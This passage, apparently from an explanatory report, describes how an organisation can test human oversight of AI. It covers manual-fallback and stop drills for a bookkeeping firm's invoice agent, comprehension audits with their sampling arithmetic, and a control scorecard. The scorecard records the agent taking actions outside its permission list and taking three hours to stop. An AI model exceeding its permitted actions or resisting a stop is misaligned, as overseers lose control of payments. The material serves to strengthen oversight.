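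The firm can track what happens to each objection. If reviewers raise 50 objections a month and a manager dismisses every one within minutes, the reviewers will probably stop objecting. The firm should not set a target for overrides, because reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct payments.

### Running the process without AI

A drill shows whether staff could take over if the agent failed. The agent handles about 950 invoices a day. If each invoice took 15 minutes and each of the eight reviewers worked on them for six hours, they could process 192 a day by hand. In the drill they might finish only 140, because two of them joined after the organisation introduced the agent and have never matched an invoice themselves.

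During the drill, the firm can let the agent process the same invoices in the background so that no supplier has to wait. It can then compare the results to learn how accurate people are without help, as well as how fast they work. If staff processed 140 invoices a day during a real failure, about 4,000 would be unpaid after a week. The firm would then need a list of which bills to pay first, and it can use the drill to check whether it has one.

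Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, recommend regular drills because they regard the capacity for oversight as a perishable skill. If a drill shows that staff depend completely on the AI's reasoning, the organisation should change how they work with it or admit that the person approving its output provides no real oversight. The ICO suggests a less drastic fallback: continuing automated processing while people check the results by hand. That would work if the agent had become less accurate, but not if its supplier had gone offline.

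A shorter drill tests whether the organisation can stop the agent. A manager orders it stopped, and the auditor times how long it keeps making payments in a copy of the system. If it takes three hours to find someone with the right password, the real agent would make about 360 more payments in that time.

### Comprehension audits

Reviewers can catch planted errors in invoices without knowing why the agent works as it does. The people who build or change an AI system need a deeper understanding, and Bodkin and colleagues propose to test it with an oral examination. They designed their comprehension audits for companies at the forefront of AI research, preferably with outside auditors who work inside the company for months. An audit goes as follows:

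1. The auditors choose a piece of work with a definite purpose, such as a change to how a model learns, however many separate code changes it took. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a drop in review comments.
2. They study the code, documents and results without telling the team. Then they give notice of a meeting, which must take place too soon for anyone to make up for a lack of understanding.
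3. The team answers questions aloud for up to about ninety minutes. People may use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or answer for them. The auditors ask follow-up questions and want to know what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it has learned since.
4. The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to give a good answer. Nobody has to explain why a model behaves as it does if the whole field doesn't know.
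5. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including releases for internal use, until the team has put things right and the auditors have confirmed it. A team that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases.

The team can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. If the meeting does not happen in time, the same restrictions apply until it does.

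Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the value of follow-up questions with a fictional team whose software runs experiments and automatically passes the best model on to other teams. The team leader explained the design well, and colleagues had reviewed every change. When asked about experiments that stop early, the leader said the software leaves them out. In fact, it filled in their missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so it could pass on a model from an unfinished experiment. Nobody knew whether that had ever happened, and the team failed the test.

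In the other example, an engineer reran a test after an odd result and discarded the first run without being able to justify it. This still passes the audit, because the engineer could explain what had happened and what remained unknown. People can fully understand a piece of work and still get it wrong, so a company also needs to measure defects.

### How many audits are enough?

Suppose a share p of all work would fail an audit. A randomly chosen piece passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent pieces all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore

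chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 25 per cent of the work would fail, 16 audits give a chance of just under 99 per cent and 17 take it past that mark. Bodkin and colleagues give these numbers:

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

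A company that passes 17 random audits can be fairly sure that less than a quarter of its work would fail an audit, but it cannot rule out a lower failure rate. If 5 per cent of its work would fail, it would still have a 42 per cent chance of passing all 17.

The formula holds only if auditors recognise every failure. If they noticed only four in five, a true failure rate of 25 per cent would look like 20 per cent, and the company would need 21 audits instead of 17. Auditing one team 17 times would also reveal little about other teams.

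### Objections to comprehension audits

The most obvious objection is the time audits take. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting training the auditors and giving them access. They consider this modest for a leading AI company. At the same rate, the 90 audits needed to find a 5 per cent failure rate would take about 4,100 auditor hours, or more than two years' work for one person. When failure rates are low, they propose relying more on warning signs to choose what to audit.

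Teams might also cram before the meeting, which Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and follow-up questions to prevent. A team that crams successfully will understand the audited work by the time of the meeting, but the results would then overstate how well teams understand the work that wasn't audited.

Auditors who depend on a company for income or access have a reason to be lenient. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer mandatory audits in which the company does not choose its auditor, with a separate board to oversee standards. They concede that few organisations have the expertise to do these audits, and that most of those now need the companies' voluntary cooperation, which puts their independence in doubt. Doubt about independence seems the hardest objection to answer without a law.

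Engineers could also become scapegoats. The proposal makes the whole team responsible for understanding the work, bans retaliation and keeps the results out of performance reviews. But managers receive the report, and everyone will know whose project delayed the release. Engineers will trust these protections only after a team fails an audit and nobody suffers for it.

Finally, a company racing its rivals might weaken the audits until everyone passes. Bodkin and colleagues reply that publishing the results would make this harder, that leaders have their own reasons to avoid losing understanding, and that rules binding all competitors would be the best protection. The first two safeguards are weak when a launch is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

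No AI company is known to have tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues list the lack of real-world experience as a limitation. In the trial they propose, failures would not force a pause. Two auditors would grade separately and should agree at least 90 per cent of the time. If the auditors found no gaps, the company would not know whether its staff understood their work well or the audits were poor at finding gaps.

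The bookkeeping firm could use a much smaller version. Whenever somebody changes the agent's instructions, the auditor might ask the person responsible to explain, without notes, what the change does and when it could go wrong. Shabad suggests starting with heavily automated work whose decisions outsiders may later challenge, and asking who could explain those decisions. He also wants boards to examine what knowledge the organisation loses whenever an experienced person leaves. Bodkin and colleagues would give a team about two months to regain its understanding of an important system after the system's expert leaves.

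### How much understanding is enough?

Any such test needs a pass mark. Lin and colleagues call it the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum a person must understand about a task to oversee AI that does it. They must be able to find faults in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to refer a case to someone else. Being good at one does not make up for being unable to do another. A doctor, for example, would need to be able to list the possible diagnoses and notice when the evidence contradicts the AI's choice, but would not need to diagnose every patient without AI.

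Lin and colleagues argue, but do not test, that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, because the AI masks the loss until something unusual happens. If ability declines gradually, a yearly test will show the trend in time. If it collapses suddenly, last year's good result may offer little protection, so staff need to stay well above the minimum.

They do not set a number, and describe the threshold as deliberately abstract so that each field can define its own. An organisation can set a minimum for finding faults by working backwards from the losses it can accept:

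catch rate needed = 1 − (acceptable escaped errors ÷ errors the AI makes)

Before AI, about 0.5 per cent of the firm's payments were wrong. To keep to that rate, the firm can miss no more than 100 errors a month. The agent makes 400, so reviewers have to catch 75 per cent of them. If a better agent made only 200, they would need to catch 50 per cent. The skill reviewers need therefore changes with every new version of the AI.

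This method does not work for the other two abilities. Nobody can calculate from monthly error counts how well a manager must understand the agent to deal with a new kind of fraud. Instead, the firm has to invent difficult cases, ask its most experienced people what a competent answer would include, and accept that they may disagree.

### A scorecard for the bookkeeping firm

An organisation can put its output and control figures on one page, and decide in advance the limit for each control figure and what it will do if the figure crosses it. If it left these decisions until a figure worsened, managers under pressure could easily find a reason to carry on.

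| Measure | Before AI | Latest | Limit | If the firm crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices paid per month | 6,000 | 20,000 | – | – |
| Cost per invoice | £4.00 | £1.60 | – | – |
| Days from arrival to payment | 6 | 1 | – | – |
| Planted errors caught | 78% | 45% | At least 75% | Accept no new clients until reviewers pass a retest |
| Errors in a random sample of 400 payments | 2 | 5 | At most 4 | Recheck similar payments from that month |
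| Approvals in under a minute | 4% | 40% | At most 10% | Reduce each reviewer's daily load |
| Override rate | 3% | 1% | None alone | Compare any large change with the planted and sampled errors |
| Agent's actions outside the permission list | – | 2 | 0 | Block the action in the software that day |
| Time to stop the agent | – | 3 hours | 15 minutes | Give the duty manager a switch and repeat the drill |
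| Share of a day's invoices that staff can process by hand | 100% | 15% | At least 20% | Give every reviewer monthly practice |
| Audited changes to the agent that someone could explain | – | 7 of 9 | All | Reverse the change until someone can |

The firm has crossed every limit it set, but a board would normally see only the first three rows, which show a great success. Five errors in a sample of 400 could be bad luck, since a firm with an unchanged error rate would get at least that many about one time in twenty. The result for the planted errors is stronger evidence because even the top of its plausible range, 60 per cent, is well below the limit.

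To bring escaped errors back to 100 a month, the firm could add an automatic check that removes at least 55 per cent of the agent's errors before reviewers see them, assuming reviewers still catch 45 per cent of the rest. Alternatively, the firm could hire nine more reviewers, at £3,500 a month each, to give every invoice a full six-minute check. This would raise the cost per invoice from £1.60 to about £3.18, still less than the £4 it cost before AI. The firm would then have to plant another set of errors to find out whether a full check catches the 75 per cent it needs.
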